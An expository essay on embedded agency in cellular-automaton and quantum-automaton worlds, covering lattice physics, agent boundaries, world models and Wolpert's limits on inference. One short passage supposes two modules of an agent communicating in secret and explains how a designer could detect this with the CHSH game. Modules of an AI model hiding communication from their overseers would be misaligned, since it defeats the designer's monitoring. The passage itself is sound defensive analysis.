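Aaronson thought an automaton with quantum cells was a more natural possibility than threads. A quantum cellular automaton is a grid of finite-dimensional quantum systems that a local, reversible quantum rule updates in discrete steps. Arrighi and Dowek's quantum version of Gandy's theorem concerns worlds of this kind. Local operations can entangle neighbouring cells and then move the entangled parts apart, so players in such a world can win 85.4% of rounds without threads.

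The simplest version, a quantum walk, contains a single particle. On a line of cells, the particle has a right-moving and a left-moving component. At each step, every component moves one cell in its own direction, and then the rule mixes the two slightly, by an amount that depends on the particle's mass m. With cells of width δx and time steps of length δt, in units where ħ = 1, the whole step is

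U = exp(−i mc²σₓ δt) · exp(−i Pσ_z δx).

Here P is the momentum, σ_z is +1 for the right-moving component and −1 for the left-moving one, and σₓ swaps them. If the particle's wavelength is much longer than a cell and its mass is small, both exponents are small, and U is close to 1 − i(mc²σₓ + Pcσ_z)δt, with c = δx/δt. In one dimension of space, the expression in brackets is the energy in Dirac's equation, the relativistic equation for the electron. Squaring it gives the familiar formula E² = (pc)² + (mc²)². *Fermion Doubling in Dirac Quantum Walks* (Gupta and Short, 2026) explains that the error over a fixed period is proportional to δt, so it disappears as the grid becomes finer. A massless particle moves one cell per step in the same direction forever. Mass makes it switch direction now and then, which slows it down.

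In three dimensions, each step consists of a move along each axis in turn. Brun and Mlodinow (2025), in *Quantum Electrodynamics from Quantum Cellular Automata*, require that the direction of the move along one axis not influence the directions along the others. This condition, together with the mixing that produces mass, calls for four matrices that all anticommute, meaning AB = −BA for any two of them. Such matrices need at least four internal states. The matrices are those of Dirac's equation, and the four states are two spin states each for the electron and its antiparticle, the positron.

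For light, Brun and Mlodinow also let the particle stay where it is along an axis. A similar condition then leads to Maxwell's equations at long wavelengths. This particle has six internal states, and the two with positive energy are the two polarisations of light. Extending both walks to many particles gives free quantum electrodynamics, in which electrons and light do not act on each other.

Other papers include the interaction. *A quantum cellular automaton for one-dimensional QED* (Arrighi, Bény and Farrelly, 2019) does so for one dimension of space, and *A relativistic discrete spacetime formulation of 3+1 QED* (Eon, Di Molfetta and colleagues, 2022) does so for two and three. In the second, the rule is a quantum circuit that repeats across space and time. Its wires follow the paths of light rays, so the speed of light is a strict limit at every step.

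In September 2026, *Non-abelian quantum cellular automata* (Bakircioglu and Arrighi, 2026) extended the method to Yang-Mills theories, which generalise electromagnetism and describe the nuclear forces. It constructs one such theory in one dimension of space. The particles come in two "colours", and the laws must stay the same even if we treat different mixtures of the colours as basic in each cell. A particle that simply hopped to the next cell would arrive with its colour expressed in the wrong convention. The automaton therefore has an extra quantum system on each link between cells, which translates between the two conventions. These systems make up the force field. Bakircioglu and Arrighi sketch how the expected continuous theory emerges as the cells shrink, but leave a proof to future work.

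Some of these models violate the assumption of finite density. A cell in Brun and Mlodinow's model can hold any number of photons, and a link in the Yang-Mills automaton has infinitely many independent states. A true automaton needs a cutoff on the number of states. Bakircioglu and Arrighi note that simply deleting a link's higher states loses some probability, so the rule is no longer exactly reversible, although the loss should be small because those states require a lot of energy. They propose a reversible cutoff but have not worked it out.

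### Unwanted particles and negative energy

The grid can also create particles that do not exist in nature, an effect called fermion doubling. In the simplest lattice version of Dirac's theory, a wave's energy depends on sin k, where k is the change in the wave's phase from one cell to the next. Since sin k is 0 at both k = 0 and k = π, waves that change sign from cell to cell have as little energy as the longest waves, and they behave like a second species of particle.

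Quantum walks have a related problem. In the usual three-dimensional walk, a wave that alternates in sign along one axis gains an extra factor of −1 at every step. If the wave alternates along two axes, the two factors cancel, and it behaves exactly like an ordinary slow particle. Such waves, called doublers, would interfere with calculations of how particles scatter. Arrighi, Bény and Farrelly's automaton has no doublers because it is one-dimensional, so there is no second factor to cancel the first.

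The waves with an uncancelled factor of −1 cause another problem, which Gupta and Short (2025), in *The Dirac Vacuum in Discrete Spacetime*, trace to the discreteness of time. Dirac's equation has solutions with negative energy, and Dirac supposed that in empty space particles already fill all of these states. No two electrons can share a state, so an ordinary electron cannot fall into a filled one. Lifting a particle out of one of these states takes energy and leaves a hole, which is an antiparticle. But when time moves in steps of δt, only the phase exp(−iEδt) matters, so energies that differ by 2π/δt are equivalent, and the possible energies form a circle. The filled half of the circle meets the empty half at E = 0 and again at E = π/δt. At the second boundary, creating a particle and its antiparticle releases energy, so empty space might fill with pairs once particles interact.

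Gupta and Short's first remedy kept the energies away from that boundary but brought doubling back. Their 2026 walks give the particle some chance of staying put at each step, which removes both problems in one dimension. In three dimensions, the same change removes the doublers and the waves near the second boundary, but two kinds of unwanted low-energy wave remain. Bakircioglu and Arrighi consider doubling "essentially settled" for such walks, though they still list it as future work for their own automaton.

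Light is harder to model. Brun and Mlodinow show that if the rule is symmetric under time reversal, every state with positive energy has a partner with negative energy. Any number of photons can share a state, so the negative-energy states cannot be filled by a sea of photons. Whether a photon's energy is positive or negative depends on how its wave extends across many cells, so an interaction confined to one cell cannot depend on the sign. It will sometimes emit photons of negative energy, which frees energy that can create an endless cascade of new particles.

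Brun and Mlodinow found a partial solution in a one-dimensional model. They spread the interaction over a range of M cells and chose its strength at each distance to produce as little negative energy as possible. In their calculations, up to M = 100, the unwanted negative-energy part fell roughly as e^(−1.755M), so each extra cell divided it by almost six. It never reaches zero at a finite range, but an interaction that covers a few dozen tiny cells would look like contact at a point to any experimenter, and the world would still be a quantum cellular automaton with a top speed. Brun and Mlodinow expect the method to work at least as well in three dimensions but have not shown it.

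### Limits on the lattice spacing

If space really is a grid, light should reveal it. Mlodinow and Brun (2025), in *Bounds on QCA Lattice Spacing from Data on Lorentz Violation*, calculated the speed of light in their automaton for wavelengths much longer than a cell:

v ≈ c(1 − kΔx · nₓn_yn_z).

Here Δx is the lattice spacing, k is 2π divided by the wavelength, and nₓ, n_y and n_z are the components of the unit vector in the direction of travel. Light moves at exactly c along the axes and slightly faster or slower in other directions, with a difference that grows with the photon's energy. For visible light on a lattice at the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, the difference is at most about 4 parts in 10²⁹.

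Astronomers can detect such small differences because they add up over long journeys. In October 2022, light from an exceptionally bright gamma-ray burst, GRB 221009A, reached Earth after travelling for about two billion years. The LHAASO observatory in China recorded more than 64,000 of its photons, with energies between 0.2 and 7 TeV. On a Planck-length lattice, a 7 TeV photon would typically arrive a few seconds early or late. The observatory's team found no delay that depended on energy. They concluded that if the speed of light changes in proportion to energy, as v = c(1 ± E/E₁), the scale E₁ must be above 10²⁰ GeV, which is about ten times the Planck energy.

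Mlodinow and Brun averaged over all directions, because nobody knows how the burst's direction would line up with a hypothetical lattice. They got an upper limit of 5.8 × 10⁻³⁶ metres for the lattice spacing, about a third of the Planck length. But they put the typical size of nₓn_yn_z at 0.346, which is too large because its maximum is 1/(3√3), or about 0.19. The correct root-mean-square value is 1/√105, or about 0.098, which raises the limit to about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. A lattice at the Planck length is therefore still possible. Even the corrected limit fails if the burst lay close to a plane containing two of the axes, where the effect almost disappears. Laboratory experiments that compare the speed of light in different directions avoid this problem, but they use photons of much lower energy, and their limit is about ten orders of magnitude weaker.

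These limits apply to one simple cubic grid without gravity. Mlodinow and Brun call including gravity "a huge open problem". In general relativity, matter changes the geometry of space, so we cannot fix in advance which regions are neighbours. Quantum walks can describe a particle in a given curved space, but describing how space responds to the particle is harder. Mlodinow and Brun doubt that a quantum theory of gravity would produce a regular grid, and an irregular one might trap waves.

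Gravity also conflicts with the way a grid stores information. A sphere with a radius of 10 cm contains about 10¹⁰² cubes as wide as the Planck length. At one bit per cube, it would hold 10¹⁰² bits, but the holographic bound allows only about 10⁶⁸. Almost all states of such a grid would therefore have to be physically impossible, and there is no obvious way for a rule that depends on only a few neighbouring cells to exclude them.

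### Consequences for an agent's design

Quantum physics matters more to an agent's designer than whether space is a grid, partly because quantum systems are hard to simulate. Recording the state of n classical two-state cells takes n bits, but a general quantum state of n such cells has 2ⁿ amplitudes. For 300 cells, that is about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy had only classical memory, she could not store an arbitrary quantum state of a speck of dust, let alone that of her whole world.

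Real matter is often easier to handle than this. Bakircioglu and Arrighi mention numerical methods that find a quantum system's low-energy states, which are the most likely to occur in nature, though computing how a system changes over time still takes exponential resources on a classical computer. An agent with a quantum computer could run the automaton's circuit in a number of operations proportional to the size of the region and the length of time. It still could not read out the whole state it computed, and nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, which limits what a predictor can learn about an agent.

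Signals still cannot travel faster than light, so an agent cannot learn about a distant event before light from it could arrive, however much entanglement the agent shares with its surroundings. A design that depends only on this delay can carry over from the Game of Life to real physics.

A design that depends on limits to correlation may not work in real physics, even if it works in a classical automaton. Suppose a designer suspects that two distant modules of an agent are communicating in secret. In a classical automaton, the designer could cut the known connections and have the modules play the CHSH game. If they reliably won more than 75% of rounds, there would have to be a hidden channel. In real physics, the modules might share entangled qubits instead, so only a win rate above 85.4% would prove that they were communicating.

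## Locality and the boundary between agent and world

In a local world, only nearby things can affect a region in the next moment. An observer can therefore draw a line around any part of a grid, list the cells that could influence it within a given time, and treat their contents as the region's input. This gives Emmy, the embedded agent described by Demski and Garrabrant, an interface much like Alexei's screen and controller, even though she is made of the same cells as everything else.

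Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalised this idea mathematically in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They study continual learning, in which a learner never settles on a final solution because the world is too big for it to master. Earlier researchers usually created this situation by capping the learner's memory or computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues wanted the limit to follow from the learner being part of the world.

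### A region as an agent

Their worlds, which they call universal-local environments, are countable collections of cells, only finitely many of which are non-blank at any time. Each cell's next state depends on finitely many cells, under a rule that is the same everywhere, and such a world can run any computation. They use the Game of Life as an example to show that such worlds exist, but do not propose programming an agent in it.

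For a region F, the k-step boundary bᵏ(F) is the set of outside cells that can affect F within k steps. The present contents of F and bᵏ(F) determine what F will contain k steps later, whatever is in the rest of the grid. An embedded automaton has input cells X, output cells Y and internal cells Θ. If their contents are x, y and θ, two functions describe its behaviour:

y = π(x, θ) and θ′ = u(x, θ).

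The first function chooses the output and the second updates the internal state. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, x is an observation, y is an action, θ is the program's memory and u is its learning rule.

The central proposition requires only that, for some k, the k-step boundary of the internal cells is exactly the input cells, or bᵏ(Θ) = X. The automaton's surroundings then form a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of a world whose state changes in response to an agent's actions, while the agent sees only part of that state. The automaton is a policy with memory, meaning a fixed way of choosing actions from observations and an internal state. The proof relies on locality, which ensures that the internal state k steps from now depends only on the present internal state and the boundary. Since the boundary consists of the input cells,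 this dependence is the function u. The rest of the grid is hidden state, which the automaton can learn about only through X.

Suppose the condition fails because a designer builds a machine with ten sensor cells on its left side and counts only those as its inputs. The boundary also includes cells above, below and to the right, so a glider (a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid) can hit the memory from the right while the sensors detect nothing. The same observation and internal state can then lead to two different next states, so there is no function u and the machine has no policy in the formal sense.

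The designer can always make the mathematics work by counting every boundary cell as an input, but then any physical influence on the agent, even a blow to the head, counts as an observation. A similar restriction applies to outputs, although Lewandowski and colleagues do not spell it out. If the region is a square and the whole ring around it is input, influences from beyond the ring can reach any cell in the ring within k steps. So only cells inside the square have a next state that depends on x and θ alone. The agent's outputs are therefore states within its own region that outside cells can read, rather than direct changes to those cells.

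Treating a collision as an input also doesn't help the agent survive it. Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, tested a glider against all of the roughly 16.8 million possible arrangements of the 24 cells immediately around it. A glider alternates between two shapes, and 99.57% of the arrangements destroyed it in one shape and 99.87% in the other. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, added a second ring of cells, because a moving glider enters cells whose next states depend on that ring. By their counts, about 0.13% of the arrangements that start with a glider at the centre still contain a glider one step later.

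These percentages weight every arrangement equally, but most Life grids settle into sparse debris, so a typical glider is safer than the percentages suggest. Still, sturdier patterns are hard to find. *Resilient Life*, by Cika, Cohen and colleagues, tested how many self-maintaining Life patterns responded to disturbances and found that they rarely recovered. Almost any input can destroy a glider, whereas Alexei's video game can't physically damage his brain. A designer who uses the dualistic picture for a local world must therefore also restrict the boundary to the small set of inputs that the agent can survive.

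### The size of the boundary

In Life, influence spreads by at most one cell per step in any direction, including diagonals. The state of an n by n square after k steps therefore depends on a larger square with sides of n + 2k cells. The number of cells in the surrounding ring is

(n + 2k)² − n² = 4k(n + k).

For a single cell, this gives 8 cells for one step and 24 for two. For a square 100 cells on a side, it gives 404 cells for one step and 30,000 for 50 steps, which is three times the 10,000 cells in the square itself.

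The larger figure can matter even to an agent that only looks one move ahead. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that one step of an automaton's program may take several steps of the world it runs in. If Emmy's program takes 50 steps of Life to process an observation, everything within 50 cells of her can interfere before she finishes.

Locality also delays sensing. An event d cells away cannot affect an agent for at least d steps, and the agent must wait at least 2d steps to see the result of anything it does there. Signals can be much slower than this limit. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it takes 400 steps to cross 100 cells.

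The agent's view of its surroundings must be partial, because the 30,000 cells in the ring have 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements and the square has only 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. For any given starting state of the square, each state it can reach 50 steps later therefore results from an average of at least 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ different surroundings. The agent cannot tell these surroundings apart, because they all leave its cells in the same state. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) describes a standard definition of perception that relies on this many-to-one mapping: two states of the environment count as the same perception if they have the same effect on the agent's next state.

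In real physics, the speed of light is so high that the guaranteed boundary is huge. To be certain what a robot will do over the next second, a predictor would need to know about everything within 300,000 km, more than three-quarters of the way to the Moon. Roboticists manage with far less because almost nothing at that distance has a noticeable effect on a robot. (Entangled particles do not enlarge the boundary, since they carry no signals.)

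If influence were instantaneous, there would be no exact finite boundary, because no finite set of input cells could satisfy the proposition's condition. In Newton's theory of gravity, for example, every mass pulls on every other mass without delay. Yet engineers who believed Newton built reliable machines, since the pull of distant objects is usually weak. Although an exact boundary requires a maximum speed of influence, a good approximate one requires only that distant influences be small or steady. Arrighi and Dowek's cell whose next state depends on the length of an arbitrarily long block has neither kind of boundary.

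### Capacity

An embedded agent is smaller than its world. A region of m two-state cells has 2ᵐ states, so if its input stays constant, it must return to an earlier state within 2ᵐ steps and then repeat the same cycle forever. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that no embedded automaton can produce every pattern of input and output.

They also propose a measure of adaptability called interactivity. Let K(s) be the length of the shortest program that prints a sequence s, and let K(s | r) be the length of the shortest program that prints s when given r. If the agent's record of inputs and outputs consists of a past p and a future f, its interactivity is

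K(f) − K(f | p).

Interactivity is high when the future is complicated but the past makes it easy to predict. By the capacity theorem, the greatest possible interactivity of an agent with capacity C is between αC and C, ignoring constants, for some fraction α below 1. A bigger agent can therefore always use its extra capacity.

The proof of the upper limit treats the whole record, including the inputs, as the agent's own product. This is sound if the agent generates all its own inputs, but the theorem does not state that assumption. Without it, the limit can fail. Suppose a one-cell agent repeatedly receives the same random million-bit string. After the first pass, the next million bits are complicated but completely predictable from the past, so the interactivity is about a million bits.

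In that setting, Lewandowski and colleagues trained neural networks to maximise an approximation of interactivity while observing only their own previous actions. Deep linear networks sustained interactivity, and deeper or wider ones did better, but it collapsed in networks with the widely used ReLU nonlinearity.

### Rocks have boundaries too

The proposition applies to any finite set of cells, not only to agents. Every such set has a k-step boundary, which an observer can call its input, and whatever the rule does to the set can serve as its update function. In this sense, even a rock or an empty patch of grid has a policy.

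The same difficulty affects attempts to prove that every successful controller contains a model of what it controls. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) discusses a doorstop, which has only one state and "achieves its goal" merely by existing. The theorem still lets an observer attribute beliefs to the doorstop, but those beliefs never change, and the paper calls this interpretation trivial.

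Perhaps agents differ from rocks in how much influence passes through their boundary. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, measured this influence for a ten-cell region of a one-dimensional automaton. They ran the automaton twice from starting states that differed in one cell, and recorded where the two runs diverged. Flipping a cell inside the region showed the region's influence on the outside, and flipping a cell outside showed the outside's influence on the region. They counted only places that a signal from the flipped cell could have reached in time.

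They also proved that control requires some flow of information when a controller faces unpredictable challenges that need different responses. But they constructed controllers with identical information flows, and only some of them succeeded. Similarly, a thermostat with its wires crossed responds to the temperature just as much as a working one. So the amount of information crossing a boundary can rule out some candidates, but it isn't enough to identify an agent.

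The experimenters also had to choose the ten cells. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that such choices are unavoidable, because nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries and important quantities can depend on which one is chosen. A fixed set of cells is an especially poor choice for anything that moves. A glider soon leaves the cells it started in, and an observer watching only those cells would conclude that it had died.

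Biehl and Polani therefore define agents' actions in terms of patterns spread over space and time. A pattern acts at time t if, in another possible history, a pattern occupies the same cells at that time, with identical surroundings, but does something different at the next step. No one could predict from the surroundings which of the two would happen. The definition works even in a deterministic world, since the two patterns can differ internally. But it requires someone to choose the candidate patterns first, and it also counts random events as actions. Biehl and Polani rely on that choice, or on a future definition of goals, to exclude the random events.

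### Ways to pick out an agent

One reply is to let the designer specify the agent at the start and give up on a lasting boundary. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, reached this position in two stages. They first put an agent's program and memory inside the world, where other things could alter them, but kept an outside computer to run the program. They then removed the outside computer and let the world's own laws do the computing. An agent of this second kind is space-time embedded. Its value after a history h is

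V(h) = Σ ρ(s | h) · [γ u(hs) + V(hs)],

where the sum is over the agent's possible next states s. Here ρ gives the probability of each next state, u is a utility function that scores histories, and γ is the weight given to that moment. The formula contains no separate actions or observations. The best agent is the initial program, up to a given length, with the highest value.

In Orseau and Ring's Game of Life example, a designer fills a square of cells, and the cells around it can start in any state. The utility is 1 as long as a chosen pattern, the agent's "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. If gliders can destroy the heart, a well-designed agent might need to detect and avoid them. The agent has a definite edge only at the start. Orseau and Ring note that the boundary may blur or disappear as soon as the agent and its surroundings interact, and they leave "What is an agent?" open.

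The formula ranks designs but doesn't identify which patterns are agents. In an empty world, a heart that never changes would get a perfect score without any machinery around it, so by this measure a rock would be an ideal agent. The ranking is useful to a designer who already has a goal and a region in mind, but less useful to someone who finds an unfamiliar pattern and wants to know whether it has goals.

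Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, addressed that second problem. The paper's aim is ethical: to define how well a whole world satisfies the preferences of everything in it. Oesterheld treats a utility function u as a hypothesis about why a structure s, meaning a particular filling of some finite set of cells, is there. By Bayes' theorem,

P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s).

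P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked s. The prior P(u) can favour simple utility functions.

For example, suppose that 1,000 structures fit in a region and that 10 of them destroy incoming gliders. A chooser who wants the gliders destroyed picks one of the 10 at random, and an indifferent chooser picks any of the 1,000. If the prior probability is 1% for wanting the gliders destroyed and 99% for indifference, finding one of the 10 structures raises the first probability to about 50%. If 500 structures destroyed gliders, finding one of them would raise it only to about 2%. An outcome that most structures would produce anyway is therefore weak evidence of a goal. Oesterheld applies the method to every structure, including rocks, and expects meaningless structures to yield high probabilities only for constant utility functions,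 which have no effect on any decision.

This is a better answer to the rock objection, but the result depends on subjective priors and on a theory of rational choice, so defining an agent again raises the problem of decision theory. Every finite set of cells counts as a structure, so Emmy, Emmy without her left foot, and Emmy plus a nearby patch of empty grid are all separate structures, and the method may count nearly the same preferences many times. The method also makes no use of locality. Oesterheld allows rules under which a cell's next state depends on any other cells, however distant.

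Vika and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, suggest studying a pattern by placing it in many different surroundings. A mask marks the cells that the pattern p will occupy, normally its live cells and a border one cell wide, and a context c fills the rest of the grid. The combined grid is c(p). A pattern is robust for a target P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the grid that starts as c(p) eventually reaches a state in P.

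An eater, for example, is a pattern that absorbs gliders arriving on a suitable path and then returns to its original form. In contexts that contain such gliders, it is robust for the target "an eater alone on the board". Vika and Kumar compare it to a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a valley. They compare a block, a motionless square of four live cells, to a bottle cap, which stays where it is but is easy to disturb.

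Vika and Kumar first counted the empty board as an optimizing system too, because small groups of stray cells die out and leave it empty again. They later realised that any finite pattern passes this test if the stray cells are far enough away, and corrected the post. Whether a pattern counts as an optimizing system therefore depends on how varied the contexts are and how narrow the target is, and they have not settled on a way to measure either.

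Vika and Kumar's second concept is retargetability. A pattern is retargetable if small changes would make it robust for other targets. For example, rotating a glider gun, which keeps emitting gliders, sends them to a different quarter of the board, and changing a Turing machine's input makes it compute something else. This doesn't exclude rocks either, unless the targets must be interesting. Moving a block is as simple as rotating a gun, and the block then "achieves" the target of having a block in the new place. Vika and Kumar also suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict, because surroundings that can alter a Turing machine's input can give it a new target.

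Vika and Kumar's proposal is the easiest of these to apply, because an experimenter can run the test. Something like Oesterheld's discount for easy targets would improve it. Locality also helps, because a pasted pattern cannot affect distant parts of the context until a signal has had time to reach them. The experimenter can therefore calculate the earliest step at which the pattern could affect each part of the grid.

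### Effects on the four problems

Locality matters most for embedded world models. It lets Emmy start with a model of her immediate surroundings and extend it only as far ahead as she needs to plan. Without locality, an exact forecast of her next state could require knowing the contents of the whole grid.

But she can never collect enough information in time to make an exact forecast. Forecasting the 100-by-100 square 50 steps ahead requires the contents of a 200-by-200 square. Information from the edges of that larger square takes about 100 steps to reach even its middle, and by then the forecast is too late. The same holds for forecasting any n-by-n square k steps ahead, because the distance from the middle of the larger square to its edge, n/2 + k, is always greater than k. More memory would not help. Emmy has to assume something about what is on its way, for example that no glider is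 coming. This obstacle is in addition to the one Demski and Garrabrant describe, which is that she is smaller than her world.

Subsystem alignment becomes somewhat easier in a local classical automaton, because a designer can list every cell through which one module could influence another and can try to wall the modules off. But isolating a module does not give it the right goals. If an optimizer arises by accident inside a larger program, nobody has drawn a boundary around it, and locality allows thousands of possible boundaries without indicating which one matters. The problem of rocks is therefore more serious for an accidental optimizer than for an agent that someone built deliberately.

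Locality affects robust delegation mainly by delaying correction. An agent that sends a successor d cells away cannot correct a mistake until at least 2d steps after it happens. In the meantime it has to rely on the successor's judgement, and locality gives it no new reason to trust that judgement.

Locality does not change the five-and-ten problem, because the faulty proof concerns what the agent's program would do, and a speed limit on signals does not affect that proof. The proposition about decision processes does not help either. It gives the agent a separate output that an analyst can imagine changing, but the grid's rule still determines that output, π(x, θ), and the agent still has to work out what would follow from an output it will not produce.

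A predictor inside a local world has the same trouble collecting information as Emmy. It therefore cannot be certain of an agent's choice unless it can rule out surprises from outside, perhaps by putting the agent in a sealed room. Most decision problems about predictors require only a high success rate, which locality does not prevent.

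## World models that must fit inside the world

Emmy has to store her model of the world in one part of that world. The counting argument behind the capacity theorem also limits what she can store. If her memory takes up M two-state cells in a grid of N, each of its 2^M states must stand for an average of 2^(N−M) different grids. If her memory fills half of a 200-cell world, that average is 2^100, or about 10³⁰. A better encoding cannot lower this average, because the argument depends only on the number of states.

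The count fails if a cell can hold a real number, because that number's digits could encode the whole grid. For example, a cell could combine the contents of two others by alternating their digits, so that 0.135… and 0.246… become 0.123456…. Determinism doesn't affect the count, because the count concerns a single moment.

Another obstacle remains even with unlimited memory and speed. Suppose a machine receives a forecast of whether it will emit a glider, then does the opposite. Any forecast that reaches the machine before it acts will be wrong. A forecaster can still be right every time by keeping the forecast private, or by being so far away that the signal arrives too late. Emmy can do neither when she forecasts her own behaviour and lets the forecast influence her.

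This diagonal argument does not need discrete cells. Chance can weaken it, if the forecast is a probability p. A machine that emits a glider with probability 1 − p makes the forecast p = ½ correct. But if the machine emits a glider exactly when p is below ½, no value of p is correct. (Reflective oracles, which belong with decision theory, deal with such cases by randomising the forecast.)

### Wolpert's limits on inference

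*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) extended the diagonal argument to every device that predicts, observes or remembers. Let U be the set of complete histories that the laws of physics allow. The device is part of the world, so each history u determines the device's setup, X(u), and its final yes-or-no answer, Y(u). Let Γ(u) be some quantity of interest, such as tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres. The device "weakly infers" Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup such that the device correctly answers "Is Γ equal to γ?" in every history that contains that setup.

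No device can infer everything. For any device that answers "yes" or "no", let Γ be the opposite of its answer in each history. Its answer to "Is Γ equal to yes?" is then wrong in every history.

That question may seem like a trick because it is about the device's own answer. Wolpert also gives a version about the future, aimed at Laplace's claim that someone who knew the present state of a classical universe could predict everything. A computer must display an answer at time t. Let G be the set of all states of the universe at time t in which the display reads "yes", and let H be the set of states these become at a later time t′. The computer is asked whether the universe will be outside H at t′. If the display reads "yes", the universe is in G and will end up in H, so the answer is wrong. If it reads "no", the universe will end up outside H, so the answer is also wrong. The computer fails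 even if someone programs the correct answer into it beforehand.

The "no" half of this example relies on reversibility, which classical mechanics has and the Game of Life lacks. In Life, a grid displaying "no" and a grid displaying "yes" might both die out by t′. The first grid would then be in H, and "no" would be correct. The general theorem still holds in Life, because Γ can depend on the whole history and not just on the state at t′. The theorem does not require discreteness or determinism, and it does not rely on chaos, quantum uncertainty or limits on computing power.

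Wolpert's result about pairs of devices is harder to dismiss as a trick. Two devices cannot both infer each other if they are distinguishable, meaning that every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Because their setups are compatible, one device can be set up to report whether the other answers "yes" while the other is set up to report whether the first answers "no". If both are right, their answers must be both the same and different.

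Wolpert also scores devices that are right only some of the time, from 0 for doing no better than chance to 1 for always being right. If two devices each have two setups, chosen by independent fair coin tosses, the product of their scores is at most ¼. Both can score ½, but if one scores 1, the other scores 0. So two agents trying to outguess each other face a limit in a random world too.

Many useful forecasts are possible despite these limits. Wolpert proves that for any single quantity, a device that infers it exists, at least mathematically. Emmy has trouble when the quantity depends on her own answer or on another agent that is predicting her.

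### Short descriptions and Hashlife

The counting argument shows that Emmy cannot have a separate model for every possible grid. She might still have an exact model of the grid she lives in, if it is regular enough to have a short description. Gosper (1984), in *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces*, used this kind of regularity in an algorithm, now known as Hashlife, for the Game of Life.

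Hashlife divides the grid into square blocks whose sides are powers of two. It stores each block as pointers to its four quadrants, which are stored the same way, down to single cells. It never stores the same block twice. An empty grid 2³² cells wide contains about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ cells, but the four quadrants of every block are identical, so Hashlife needs only 33 entries, one for each size of block. Changing a single cell adds at most 33 more.

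The algorithm compresses time in a similar way. Because of Life's speed limit, a 16 by 16 block completely determines what its central 8 by 8 square will contain four steps later. Hashlife calculates this result once, stores it with the block, and looks it up whenever the same block appears again, anywhere in the grid.

To advance a 16 by 16 block, Hashlife takes nine overlapping 8 by 8 blocks inside it and finds the centre of each two steps later. It combines these centres into four overlapping 8 by 8 blocks and finds their centres after another two steps. Together, these four centres form the centre of the original block four steps later. Larger blocks work the same way, each using 13 smaller results, and Hashlife applies Life's rule directly only to 4 by 4 blocks. A block 2ⁿ cells wide moves its centre forward 2ⁿ⁻² steps at once, so large repeated blocks allow enormous jumps in time.

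Gosper tested the program on a puffer train, a pattern that travels across the grid and leaves debris behind. Once the initial explosion settled into regular oscillations, the simulation's speed doubled every two or three minutes. An article in Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, describes using the same algorithm to run Life patterns for trillions of generations.

Hashlife's speed-up fails when the grid does not repeat itself. There are only 65,536 possible 4 by 4 blocks, so they soon recur even in a random grid. But there are 2⁶⁴ possible 8 by 8 blocks, and a million random ones would almost certainly all be different. Hashlife would then have to calculate nearly every large result from scratch and store it. It also needs a deterministic rule, because under a stochastic rule the same block can have different futures. With exact real-valued cells, two blocks would hardly ever match.

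Compression answers the objection that a complete world model would have to contain a copy of itself, and so on forever. A short program can generate a complete description of a world that includes the program. Von Neumann's self-copying machine already used a similar trick, treating one set of instructions both as a plan to follow and as data to copy. But an agent that has seen many different things has a memory full of irregular data, so Emmy may be one of the least compressible parts of her world. And if she used the model to find out what she was about to do, the diagonal argument would apply again.

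### Computational irreducibility and coarse rules

Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting its future state takes about as much computation as simulating every step. He suggested that such systems are common in nature and that they explain why science has had so little success with complex systems. If so, Emmy could have a perfect model of her surroundings and still be unable to run it faster than the surroundings themselves change.

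Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, replied that this pessimism assumes the forecaster wants every detail. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. A coarse-graining describes a system using fewer, larger-scale variables that follow a rule of their own, and Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for exact coarse-grainings of the 256 elementary cellular automata. These are rows of two-state cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next state for each of the eight possible neighbourhoods, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

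Their method groups the cells into blocks of N. A computer runs the original rule for N steps on every possible row of three blocks, and records what the middle block becomes. Israeli and Goldenfeld then choose a projection P, which replaces each block by a single symbol and so discards information. The projection works if there is a coarse rule g such that

P(F(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = g(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃))

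for all blocks x₁, x₂ and x₃, where F gives the middle block after N steps. In other words, simulating and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying and then applying the coarse rule once. If two rows look the same after projection but lead to different symbols, the projection fails and the search moves on to another.

Rule 146 is a good example because its patterns look random. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if its neighbourhood is 111, 100 or 001, and 0 otherwise. Let N be 3, and let P replace a block by 1 if it is 111 and by 0 otherwise. The coarse rule is then rule 128, under which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Here are 15 cells of rule 146 on the left, with the coarse row on the right. Each step omits the end cells, whose next states depend on cells outside the row.

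```
start   010 111 111 111 001     0 1 1 1 0
step 1   00 011 111 110 11
step 2    0 101 111 100 0
step 3      000 111 010           0 1 0
```

Projecting the last row on the left gives 0 1 0, the same result as one step of rule 128 on the right. Rule 128 is easy to predict without simulation, because every run of 1s loses one cell from each end at each step. A solid run of 3,000 cells under rule 146 becomes 1,000 coarse cells, which disappear after 500 coarse steps. So the last solid block disappears after 1,500 steps of rule 146, whatever complicated patterns form around it.

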